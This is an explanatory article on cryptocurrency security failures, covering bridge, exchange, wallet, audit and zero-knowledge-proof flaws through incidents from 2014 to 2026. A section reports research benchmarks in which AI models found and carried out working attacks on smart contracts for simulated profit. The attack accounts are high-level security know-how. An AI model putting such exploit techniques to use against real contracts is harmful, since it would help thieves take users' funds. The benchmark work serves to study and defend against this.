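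In November 2026 an attacker created fake CYBER tokens on Solana and used them to unlock 5.21 million real ones on Ethereum. The unlocked tokens sold for about $990,000, according to White's *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million*. Ethereum's nodes can confirm that a bridge approved a withdrawal, but they don't follow Solana, so they can't check whether the tokens there were genuine.

Most early bridges relied on a group of signers. The Ronin bridge served players of the online game Axie Infinity, and any five of its nine validators could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, which ran another, allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission.

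In March 2022 thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems, reportedly by sending an engineer a fake job offer. They got the company's four signatures and used the old permission to obtain the fifth. A thief was supposed to have to deceive or rob five parties, but breaking into one company was enough. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar stablecoin, worth about $620 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

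### A true signature on a false report

Thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO in April 2026 without needing to steal a signing key. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token representing ether it has locked up for customers, and its bridge used software from a company called LayerZero. LayerZero lets each application choose its own "verifiers", which watch one blockchain and sign reports about it for another. Kelp had earlier required two verifiers but had since chosen to use only one, run by LayerZero itself.

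LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes the attack. On 6 March the thieves tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malware, which gave them access to the company's servers. There they altered two nodes that the verifier consulted. The altered nodes returned false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools, so the tools detected no problem. On 18 April the thieves flooded an outside provider of blockchain data with traffic, so the verifier fell back on the two altered nodes alone. About an hour later it signed a report of a transfer that had never happened, and the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH.

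The signature was genuine, and the verifier's software ran as written. LayerZero ran the two nodes itself, as advocates of "don't trust, verify" recommend. But running a node protects its owner only while nobody else can change the data it returns, and the contract on Ethereum could not inspect LayerZero's servers.

The companies disagreed over who was to blame. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, said that the company's protocol had "functioned exactly as intended" and that Kelp had ignored advice to use several verifiers. Kelp replied that LayerZero's own guides presented a single verifier as the normal starting point, and cited an analysis showing that 47% of about 2,665 active applications also used one. The security firm OpenZeppelin partly supported each side, finding that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers but that its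 default was one.

Three weeks later LayerZero admitted that it had been wrong to let its verifier be the only one for large sums, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). It stopped signing for applications that used no other verifier, and began moving its default settings to five verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. A second verifier would probably have stopped this theft if it got its data from different nodes, because two verifiers that get their data from the same compromised server would sign the same false report.

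### When 150 validators share one flaw

Chainflip, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, spread its trust much more widely. According to White, its 150 validators each held a share of the keys to its vaults, 100 had to cooperate to sign a payment, and the network replaced the keys every three days. Yet on 21 November 2026 an attacker produced valid signatures and took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

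Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a provisional explanation, parts of which investigators have yet to confirm. The attacker registered as a new validator with the minimum deposit. The account never joined the 150 validators who held key shares, but they had to accept connections from it because newcomers need to communicate with them. The attacker apparently used those connections to exploit a flaw in a networking program included with every validator's software, and copied the key shares from their machines. The theft began less than 20 hours after the account registered.

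If each validator's machine had an even chance of being compromised, independently of the rest, a thief would collect 100 or more of the 150 shares only about once in 37,000 attempts. That is little reassurance when all the machines run the same program, because one flaw can compromise them all. Splitting the key protected Chainflip against dishonest validators, but its users also depended on the people who wrote a networking program that few users had heard of.

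Replacing the keys did not help either, since the attacker needed less than three days. Two automated warnings went to a channel that Chainflip had not yet connected to its emergency system. The first person able to respond came online 71 minutes after the first theft, when both vaults were already empty.

### Bridges that check the other chain

Some bridges check the other blockchain's consensus instead of relying on signers. The contract that releases the money acts as a light client of that chain. On a proof-of-stake chain, it stores the validators' public keys and accepts a block header only if holders of at least two thirds of the locked coins have signed it. Whoever requests the payment also supplies a Merkle proof that the deposit is in that block. Cosmos, a family of blockchains, has connected its members this way since 2021.

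Anyone can deliver the header and the proof, because false ones fail the check. The thieves who robbed Kelp DAO would have gained nothing by altering LayerZero's nodes if the bridge had worked this way. They would have needed signatures from the other chain's own validators.

These bridges are harder to build between chains with different designs. Ethereum has too many validators for a contract to check all their signatures, so about every 27 hours Ethereum randomly selects a committee of 512 to sign headers for light clients. An attacker with a third of all validators would have almost no chance of controlling two thirds of the committee. Newer bridges use a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that somebody carried out a long computation correctly, so the contract can confirm thousands of signatures by checking one proof.

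Cheaper networks such as Arbitrum pose a different problem because they have no large set of validators whose signatures could serve as proof. They normally allow about a week for challenges to the results they post on Ethereum. A bridge can check those results by waiting until the week has passed, but many customers prefer one that relies on signers and pays within minutes.

Users of a proof-checking bridge still have to trust the validators of the other chain. If the validators have staked $10 million and the bridge holds $1 billion for its users, the validators could profit from signing a false header even after losing their stake. On a proof-of-work chain, an attacker could deposit coins, collect the matching tokens elsewhere and then rewrite the chain so that the deposit disappears.

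The proofs also cover only what the other chain recorded. In December 2026 an attacker exploited a bug in the ApeChain blockchain and doubled a balance of one token 28 times in a single transaction. The attacker then moved about 138 million of the resulting tokens, worth $9.87 million, to Ethereum over the official bridge, White reports. A proof of the inflated balance would have been valid, because ApeChain had recorded it.

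Mistakes in the checking code can be just as expensive. In October 2022 the bridge of BNB Chain, a network linked to Binance, accepted a forged Merkle proof and created 2 million new coins, worth about $570 million. The validators halted the network before the thief could move most of the coins off it. Whenever the other chain changes how its validators sign, someone also has to update the contract that checks their signatures, so users have to trust whoever can upgrade it.

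## Why do most users still rely on exchanges, wallets and other companies?

In the car example, Alice and Bob held their own keys, and Bob ran a full node. Most cryptocurrency owners do neither. They leave their coins with a custodian, a company such as an exchange that holds the keys for them. The balance a customer sees on an exchange's website is an entry in the company's own accounts, and the blockchain shows only that the company has coins.

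In 2025 the analytics firms Glassnode and CryptoQuant estimated that exchanges held between 2.5 and 3 million bitcoins. US exchange-traded funds, which also use custodians, held about 1.3 million more. Together they held roughly a fifth of all bitcoins. The share of bitcoin owners who use a custodian is probably much higher, because a few large holders own most of the coins and small customers often never withdraw theirs.

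Few bitcoin owners run a node. Monitors could reach 27,046 Bitcoin nodes in August 2026, while the exchange Crypto.com estimated that 337 million people owned bitcoin at the end of 2024. That is about one node for every 12,500 owners. The count misses nodes that accept no incoming connections, and the estimate of owners is rough, but even with ten times as many nodes, there would be fewer than one for every thousand owners.

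### What self-custody demands

A new wallet generates a recovery phrase, usually of 12 or 24 ordinary words, and computes all the owner's keys from it. The owner has to write the phrase down and protect it from fire, loss and theft for as long as they keep coins in the wallet. Anyone who finds the paper can take the coins, and the owner's heirs can't recover them without it. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated in 2017 that owners had permanently lost between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoins. One owner, James Howells, threw away a hard drive in Wales in 2013 that held the key to about 8,000. Most such losses date from years when a bitcoin was worth very little and people took less care.

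Mistakes are also final. In one common fraud, a thief creates an address that resembles one the victim often pays, sends a tiny payment from it, and hopes the victim will later copy it from the list of past transactions. In May 2024 a trader sent about $68 million to such an address. The thief returned most of it after negotiations, but no bank or court could have reversed the payment. Owners known to hold their own keys also risk violence. In January 2025, kidnappers in France cut off a finger of David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger.

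Running a Bitcoin node is easier than guarding a key. Bitcoin's transaction record takes up more than 700 gigabytes, and a home computer may need several days to check it all, but the software can delete old blocks once it has checked them. An Ethereum node needs about two terabytes of fast storage. The equipment costs a few hundred dollars, so buying it makes little sense for someone who owns $200 of bitcoin. Running a node also does nothing to stop a thief who has copied the owner's key.

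Finally, people are paid in ordinary money and owe rent and taxes in it, so somebody with a bank account has to exchange it for coins and back. Even a careful owner usually goes through a company to buy and sell coins.

Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, the largest exchange, wrote in 2022 that most people still preferred to use a centralised exchange rather than hold their coins themselves and risk losing them, Forkast reported. Zhao had a commercial interest in making this claim, but the figures above are consistent with it.

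### Wallets that ask a company what the blockchain contains

People who keep their own keys usually still don't read the blockchain themselves. A phone or web browser can't run a full node, so the application gets its blockchain data from somebody else's server. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded the messaging app Signal, built two small Ethereum applications to see how such software worked. In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), he found that almost all applications got this data from one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, and did nothing to check it.

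Marlinspike also made a digital collectible that showed different pictures to different viewers. After the marketplace OpenSea removed it from its site, it also vanished from his own wallet, because the wallet got its list of collectibles from OpenSea. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner. His explanation was that people "don't want to run their own servers, and never will".

A dishonest server can't spend a user's coins because it doesn't have the key, but it can hide a balance, invent an incoming payment, or refuse to answer. In March 2022, Infura mistakenly cut off users in Venezuela while applying new sanctions.

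The technical part of this problem now has a solution. In November 2022 the investment firm a16z released Helios, a light client for Ethereum that is small enough to run in a browser. It checks each answer from a server against block headers signed by the same committee of 512 validators that bridges use. A wallet with Helios can keep using Infura's servers and will detect a false answer, though it can't force a server to reply. Adoption has been slower, and in late 2025 MetaMask, the most popular Ethereum wallet, still sent its requests to Infura by default. Some of its users saw balances of zero when Amazon's data centres failed that October.

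### Exchanges that lost their customers' coins

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, handled most of the world's Bitcoin trading in 2013. In February 2014 it stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy, reporting that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Thieves had been draining the exchange since 2011, and for more than two years customers saw balances that it did not have enough coins to cover. The bankruptcy trustee began repaying customers in bitcoin in 2024.

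The exchange FTX failed in November 2022 because of fraud inside the company. It had secretly lent billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. When customers tried to withdraw their money, about $8 billion was missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, kept most of its ether in a multisignature wallet with offline keys, as security specialists recommend. On 21 February 2025 its signers approved what looked like a routine transfer on a website run by Safe, the company that made the wallet software. Thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the site so that it showed Bybit's signers one transaction and sent another to their signing devices. The devices displayed the real transaction only as a string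 of code that the signers couldn't interpret. That transaction replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves controlled, and they took about $1.5 billion. Requiring several signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same website. Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to keep paying withdrawals.

Bitget, another exchange, suffered a breach in September 2026. Binance's followed a month later and was more than four times the size of Bybit's.

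### The theft from Binance

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance published its findings five days later, and Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) give the main steps:

1. In June an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded an altered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the thieves had already learned who worked on its wallets.
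2. In September someone posing as a project director offered another engineer a job. After two interviews the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software missed.
3. On 20 October the thieves used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the machines of two wallet engineers. On one they found a credential that let them install software on Binance's servers.
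4. On 29 October they ran a script that told Binance's wallet-signing service to approve their transfers. Within four minutes, 233 million XRP had left five hot wallets, which are wallets whose keys are on computers connected to the internet. Some 18,270 bitcoins and other coins followed.

Binance has found no evidence that a private key leaked. The thieves didn't need one, because the signing service held the keys and signed what they told it to. As at Drift, every signature was valid.

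Stopping customers' withdrawals did not stop the theft. Ethereum's EIP-7702 feature lets an account's owner sign over control to a smart contract. The thieves had obtained such permissions in advance, and these kept working until Binance revoked them one by one, according to *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). TRM Labs found that the thieves had rehearsed for at least 36 hours, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026).

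All of this except the tracing comes from Binance's own investigation, which outside experts had not yet reviewed in early November. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blamed for the Bybit theft, and North Korea denied it. Estimates of the amount stolen vary with the prices used. Chainalysis estimated $5.9 billion and TRM Labs $6.36 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

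IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reported that customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion in the first days. Binance reopened withdrawals in stages from 1 November, and Cabral (2026), in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*, reported the end of the freeze on 27 November. The company covered the whole loss from an emergency fund, part of a second insurance fund and its own treasury. Customers lost access for days or weeks in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, but apparently lost no coins. An individual whose key leaks has no company to cover the loss. However, Brooks (2026), in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, reported that the emergency fund now holds only about $500 million. After another theft of this size, customers would depend on a company treasury they can't inspect.

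### The power to freeze

About 40% of the stolen money was in stablecoins issued by Circle, Ripple and Tether. The contract behind such a token usually contains a list of blocked addresses, which the issuer controls. When somebody sends tokens, the contract checks the list and blocks the transfer if the sender is on it, even if the sender's signature is valid.

The issuers used this power within hours. Binance first announced that about $3 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen, then reduced the figure to $2.85 billion. TRM Labs estimated on the night of the theft that $2.4 billion was in coins that no issuer could freeze. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) that it had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion in assets. As Bureaucracy Times points out, the department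 did not say how much had gone back to Binance.

The same announcement included a court action for over $1.1 billion in USDC, Circle's dollar token, according to *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026). Prosecutors don't have the thieves' keys, but they don't need them because Circle has agreed to create new tokens to replace the frozen ones if prosecutors win.

Someone who keeps USDC in a private wallet holds a claim on Circle that Circle can cancel. When the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 at the service's addresses without having to decide whether each depositor had done anything wrong.

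### Proof of reserves

After FTX failed, many exchanges offered what they call proof of reserves, a way for customers to check that their coins were still there. It combines a list of what the exchange owes with evidence of what it holds.

Suppose an exchange has four customers. It builds a Merkle tree with one leaf for each account, containing a balance and a hash of the account's details. Unlike the tree in a Bitcoin block, this one also adds up the balances at each step:

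| Part of the tree | Made from | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | Alice's account | 5 |
| Leaf B | Bob's account | 3 |
| Leaf C | Carol's account | 8 |
| Leaf D | Dan's account | 4 |
| Branch AB | Leaves A and B | 8 |
| Branch CD | Leaves C and D | 12 |
| Root | Branches AB and CD | 20 |

The exchange publishes the root and gives Alice leaf B and branch CD so that she can check her balance. She computes leaf A from her own details, joins it to B, joins the result to CD, and compares the outcome with the published root. If they match, the total of 20 includes her 5 coins. The exchange then names blockchain addresses that hold at least 20 coins and signs a message with their keys to show that it controls them.

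In this basic version, Alice learns that another customer has 3 coins, and a dishonest exchange can enter negative balances. If it records Dan's balance as −4, branch CD shrinks to 4 and the root to 12, so the exchange appears to owe 8 fewer coins than it does, and Alice and Bob notice nothing unusual. Binance and some other exchanges fix both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that no balance is negative and that the total is correct without revealing anyone's balance.

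Even with that proof, the exchange can leave Dan out, and only Dan can detect it. Few customers check, but a few may be enough. If the exchange drops 1,000 accounts and each owner has an independent 1% chance of checking, the probability that nobody notices is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For 100 accounts, it is 37%. This calculation overstates the method's reliability, because an exchange knows which customers never log in and can drop their accounts.

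The tree doesn't include debts to anyone other than customers. An exchange might hold 20 coins, owe its customers 20, and have promised the same 20 to a lender as security. It would pass the test, but if it failed the next day, its customers might have to compete with the lender for the coins. An exchange that had lost 8 coins could also pass by borrowing 8 for the hour of the snapshot and returning them afterwards, because a signature shows that the exchange controls the coins but not whether it borrowed them.

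Binance took a new snapshot on 31 October, two days after the theft. Binance (2026) said the full proof would take 40 to 50 hours to compute and would cover ten cryptocurrencies, all of them fully backed. Binance had by then replaced 90% of the stolen assets. The other 10% were less-traded tokens outside those ten, so the proof covered none of the missing coins. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) reported that Binance finished the proof on 2 November. On 5 November, Daodu (2026), in *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins*, still called the company's biggest proof unverifiable.

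A snapshot also goes out of date. Crypto.com's public report still shows its balances from December 2022, according to *Crypto.com’s Proof-of-Reserves Gap Fuels Transparency Questions* (Smith, 2026).

The method is still better than nothing. FTX's bankruptcy managers found that it held only about 0.1% of the bitcoins its customers thought they had. FTX would have struggled to borrow nearly 100,000 bitcoins quietly for an hour, so an honest attempt at this test would almost certainly have exposed it, although a well-run exchange with large hidden debts would pass.

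### When the wallet itself is weak

Customers who distrust exchanges can buy a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps keys offline. The COLDCARD, made by the Canadian company Coinkite, was popular with the most cautious Bitcoin owners. On 30 July 2026 thieves began emptying wallets whose keys came from these devices. They took 1,083 bitcoins from 1,196 addresses in the first 41 minutes, according to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

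The thieves never touched the devices. A COLDCARD has a hardware random number generator, but a configuration error in March 2021 made its software use a weaker generator to create recovery phrases. A properly generated 12-word phrase has 128 bits of randomness. *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the error reduced the randomness to about 40 bits on two older models and 72 bits on newer ones.

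Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion phrases. A thousand computers, each testing a million phrases a second, could try them all in 18 minutes. With 72 bits, the same computers would need about 150,000 years, so the older models were much easier targets. The thieves could search for all the victims at once because the blockchain is public, and they could check each guess against every address that held coins.

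An owner had almost no way of noticing the error. A phrase drawn from a trillion possibilities looks like one drawn from the full range and passes the same tests. At least 15 security reviews missed the error over five years. Roberts (2026), in *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*, describes the victims as people who "did everything right". They had switched from relying on an exchange to relying on Coinkite's programmers.

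COLDCARD owners could have protected themselves by rolling dice to make their own phrase, or by using a multisignature wallet with devices from different makers, which would have survived the failure of one. Both take more effort than most people will make. Coinkite later counted losses of 1,778.84 bitcoins from more than 8,600 addresses, and in late November it had still not decided on compensation, according to Whale Alert's *Coldcard firmware flaw led to weak Bitcoin wallet seeds* (2026).

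Other wallet makers have treated their customers better. After a flaw in one version of Trust Wallet's browser extension cost users about $7 million, Zhao promised refunds, as Asianet Newsable's *Binance’s CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack* reported. Even with self-custody, these users depended on a company to write safe software and, when it failed, to refund their losses.

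### What failed in 2026

The breakdown below covers ten thefts from 2026 with published loss estimates. They are not the year's ten largest, because it omits Bitget and others.

| What failed | Thefts | Loss | Share | Share without Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Binance | $6,340 million | 89.3% | 0% |
| Administrators' keys or price systems | Drift, Ostium | $319 million | 4.5% | 42% |
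| Bridge or cross-chain message | Kelp DAO, Chainflip, Hydration, Cyber | $308 million | 4.3% | 41% |
| Device | COLDCARD | $112 million | 1.6% | 15% |
| Contract or blockchain code | ApeChain, Moonwell | $19 million | 0.3% | 2% |

The ranking depends on the Binance incident, which made up 97.4% of October's estimated $6.47 billion in losses, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026). The other 44 incidents averaged less than $4 million. Without Binance, the ranking depends on how much was lost at Bitget. A separate tally put total losses for September at $766 million. If all of that had been lost at Bitget, custodians would account for half of the losses excluding Binance.

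A few incidents also accounted for most of the losses in earlier periods. Bybit made up about 65% of the $2.3 billion that TRM Labs counted for the first half of 2025. Drift and Kelp DAO together made up about 60% of the $972 million for the first half of 2026, which had a record 207 incidents. Cryptocurrency therefore seemed to have become more dangerous by number of incidents but safer by dollars lost, until losses in October reversed the dollar trend.

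The boundaries between the rows are also debatable. Chainflip's attacker copied shares of keys, and Binance's used a service that held keys. Grouping the thefts by how they began gives a steadier result. At Binance, Drift and Kelp DAO, the thieves first deceived somebody who worked on the system, with a fake job, a misleading request for a signature or a malicious download. Those three cases make up 98% of the losses in the table. Without Binance, the other two still make up 78%.

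None of this shows that a coin is safer in a private wallet. Custodians hold far more coins than a bridge does, so thieves have more to take from them. Tallies of thefts also exclude bitcoins that owners lost by forgetting passwords or discarding hard drives, and these may outnumber the bitcoins lost in all exchange failures combined.

### Did the on-chain markets do better than FTX?

Defenders of cryptocurrency say that the collapse of FTX supports their case. FTX was a conventional company whose managers misused customers' money in accounts that outsiders couldn't see. Meanwhile, Uniswap, Aave and other markets run by smart contracts continued to handle trades, make loans and sell the collateral behind bad loans throughout November 2022. Their users could see the collateral and withdraw their money.

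On-chain markets did keep settling trades when FTX collapsed, and FTX's customers would have been much better off if they could have inspected its books as openly. But some of these markets depended on FTX. Serum, an exchange run by smart contracts on Solana, had a key that could replace its code, and people connected with FTX controlled it. After thieves broke into FTX during its collapse, developers feared that the key was no longer safe, so they abandoned Serum and launched a copy. Solana tokens that represented bitcoins entrusted to FTX lost most of their value, even though their contracts still transferred them correctly.

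The argument also treats exchanges as separate from cryptocurrency, although most people have no other practical way to get it. On-chain markets have since had large losses of their own, including those at Drift and Kelp DAO, whose customers had no treasury like Binance's to cover them.

Those markets also do much of their business in dollar tokens that companies issue. In March 2023 Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of the money backing its token, USDC, was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 90 cents, and the contracts kept settling trades at that price all weekend. It recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

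## Can the code and the cryptography themselves be relied on?

The markets that kept trading while FTX collapsed run on public code, so users can in principle check what a contract does before depositing, but few people are able to. A large lending market has thousands of lines of code, and its behaviour also depends on the other contracts it calls. The DAO's code was public too, and thousands of people bought its tokens before someone exploited the flaw in it.

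Most users therefore rely on auditors, firms that examine a contract and list the flaws they find. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit usually lasts a few weeks and covers one version of the code. Automated tools used to add little. In 2023 Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues tested five of them on 127 large attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 8% of the attacks and $149 million of the losses, and the only flaw they would have caught was re-entrancy, the one in The DAO.

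An expert can read every line of a contract and still miss a flaw introduced by the compiler, the program that translates the readable code programmers write into the instructions that nodes run. In July 2023 thieves took about $70 million from pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' code included a lock against re-entrancy, but some versions of the compiler for the Vyper language had translated it incorrectly, so the lock did not work.

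### Flaws that survived the auditors

Balancer, an exchange run by smart contracts, launched its second version in 2021. By the usual count, four firms had audited it a total of eleven times. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took about $128 million from its pools on several blockchains.

The attacker exploited a rounding flaw in Balancer's code. Contracts count tokens in whole numbers of a very small unit, so they have to round the results of their calculations. Rounding should always favour the pool, but one step favoured the trader. The error is too small to exploit when a pool holds billions of units, so the attacker first traded a pool's balance down to a handful of units, where rounding 8.9 down to 8 is an error of about 10%. The errors from many small trades within one transaction then added up to a badly wrong price.

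Trail of Bits, one of the auditors, wrote afterwards that it had reported similar rounding problems in Balancer's code years earlier but had been unable to tell whether anyone could profit from them. Balancer's team could pause only its newer pools, because the designers had allowed pauses only for a limited time after each pool's launch.

Balancer's years of safe operation under several auditors turned out to be weaker evidence of its safety than many depositors had thought. This does not show that audits are useless, because nobody can list the thefts they have prevented, and well-audited contracts hold more money, so attackers study them harder.

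In September 2026 someone exploited a flaw in the Liquid Network and took about 4,000 bitcoins, worth around $200 million at December's price. Liquid is a separate blockchain whose tokens represent bitcoins that a federation of companies keeps locked up. Nobody can reverse a settled Bitcoin payment, so Liquid's users depended on whoever held the stolen coins to return them, and most were returned.

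### AI models as auditors and thieves

AI models have made it much cheaper to search for such flaws. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of ten models on copies of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models found working attacks on 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds.

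Some models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after March 2025. The models succeeded on 19 of them. The researchers also gave two models 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws and could have taken $3,694. The search with one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

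Even a profit of $218 means that an automated search can be worthwhile for contracts too small to justify a skilled person's time. The researchers calculated that the amount the models stole in simulation had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, although a few contracts with large balances can distort that rate.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test built from 120 flaws that human auditors had found. The newest model they tried, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 72% of the attacks, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which was six months older. The models did worse when they had to list every serious flaw in a project, as an auditor would, and the best found fewer than half. Companies have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones.

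Developers can run the same searches before they publish a contract, and at $1.22 they have little excuse not to. But a thief needs only one serious flaw that the developer missed. The searches also do least to protect old contracts that nobody can change, because finding a flaw in one mainly helps thieves.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Some contracts depend on advanced mathematics as well as on their code. One is Tornado Cash, the service that hides where coins come from. A user who deposits one ether also submits the hash of a secret number, and the contract stores all these hashes in a Merkle tree. To withdraw the ether to a new address, the user has to prove that they know one of the secrets, without revealing which.

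The user does this with a zero-knowledge proof. The claim to be proved, called the statement, is "I know a secret whose hash is in this tree, and this serial number comes from the same secret." The user's computer (the prover) produces a proof a few hundred bytes long. The contract (the verifier) checks the proof, pays out one ether and records the serial number so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice. The proof reveals nothing about the secret beyond the truth of the statement.

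The contract's safety depends on soundness, which means a prover has practically no chance of passing the check with a false statement. If soundness fails, someone who deposited nothing can withdraw other people's ether.

To build a proof, software first turns the statement into a set of equations, which programmers call a circuit, and then combines them into polynomials. In the simplest terms, two polynomials are identical if the statement is true and different if it is false. Two different polynomials can still agree at a few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal at 1 and at 2, but at 5 they give 25 and 13. Polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the verifier can compare them at a single random point *s*, chosen from *p* possibilities:

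Chance that a false statement passes ≤ d / p

In Tornado Cash's proof system, *p* is about 2^254. Even if *d* is a million, the chance is less than one in 10^70.

The calculation assumes the prover doesn't know *s* in advance. A prover who knew the verifier would test the point 2 could submit *x*² in place of 3*x* − 2 and pass. The system therefore has to let the prover calculate with *s* without learning it.

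Elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them, make this possible. Someone takes a starting point *G*, multiplies it by *s*, *s*² and so on, and publishes the resulting points. The prover can combine these to evaluate a polynomial at *s* without learning *s*. The verifier uses an operation called a pairing to check that the hidden results are consistent. Only certain curves have a practical pairing, including BN254, the curve Tornado Cash uses.

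Finding *s* from *G* and *sG* is called the discrete logarithm problem. No published method lets an ordinary computer solve it in a reasonable time on a well-chosen curve, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist. Cryptographers are confident that the problem is hard because decades of attempts to find one have failed.

Somebody also has to choose *s* and then forget it. Projects do this in a setup ceremony, in which each participant multiplies the running result by a secret number and then deletes that number. Tornado Cash's ceremony in 2020 had 1,114 contributions. Reconstructing *s* from the secret numbers requires all of them, so one honest participant is enough to prevent this. Participants who deleted their own number don't have to trust anybody else about this step. But anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem on BN254 can compute *s* from the published points,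 however many people took part.

### Coins that nobody could count

Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. Its first proof system came from an academic paper. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that develops Zcash, found that the setup described in the paper published some points that honest provers did not need. A dishonest prover could use them to turn the proof of a true statement into an accepted proof of a false one, and so create coins from nothing.

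Specialists had studied the paper for about four years, and one had found a different flaw in it in 2015. The Zcash code implemented the paper's setup correctly, so comparing the code with the paper would not have revealed the problem.

Only four people at the company knew about the flaw until Zcash replaced the proof system in a planned upgrade on 28 October 2018. The extra points were in the public transcript of the setup ceremony, so the company took the transcript down and kept up a cover story that someone had deleted it by accident. It published the truth on 5 February 2019.

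The company found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. The best evidence is that no more coins had left the part of Zcash that hides payments than had entered it. Amounts are visible when coins enter or leave, so the totals can be compared. But a counterfeiter could have withdrawn fake coins undetected as long as honest owners left enough real ones behind. If someone had exploited Bitcoin's inflation bug of the same year, anyone could have found the extra coins in the public record. Zcash's users gave up that check for privacy and relied on the soundness of the proofs instead.

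### Missing equations and skipped steps

Most known flaws in proof systems are less subtle. Chaliasos and other colleagues collected 141 of them for a 2024 survey, mainly from audit reports. Ninety-nine were in the circuits, and in about 96% of those the programmer had left out an equation.

Suppose a circuit is meant to prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, with a remainder of 2. The programmer writes the equation 17 = 5*q* + *r* but forgets to require that *r* is smaller than 5. A prover can submit *q* = 1 and *r* = 12, and the verifier will accept 1 as the answer. Honest users always submit 3, so ordinary testing never reveals the mistake.

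Tornado Cash had a mistake of this kind in 2019. Because of one wrong symbol in a public software library, Tornado Cash's circuit computed a hash without requiring the prover to use the result. The developers used the flaw to empty their own contract before a thief could, then repaid the users through a corrected contract.

Later discoveries have added other kinds of failure:

- In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a type of system that has no setup ceremony and derives its random point from a hash of the prover's own messages. Their attack needs a specially designed program, but it worked against a standard technique that researchers had considered safe in practice.
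- In April 2025 Solana's developers learned of a flaw in a proof system for hiding token balances. A forger could have created unlimited numbers of the affected tokens. Validators installed a fix within about two days, and the public learned about it in May.
- Ethereum nodes have a built-in function for calculations on BN254. Sanso (2025), in *CVE-2025-30147*, describes a flaw in how one node program, Besu, handled them. Besu could have disagreed with the other programs about which results were valid. Its developers fixed it in the next release.
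- In February 2026 attackers forged proofs to two small privacy applications, Veil Cash and FoomCash, whose developers had skipped the last step of the setup. FoomCash lost about $2.3 million, most of which friendly hackers had taken first in order to return it.

People can fix all of these flaws once they know about them, by adding an equation, repeating a setup or changing a program. A fast solution to the discrete logarithm problem would be worse, because even correct code that uses the same curve would fail.

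### Three announcements in five days

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. In their joint statement, they said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, published the statement. It also told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

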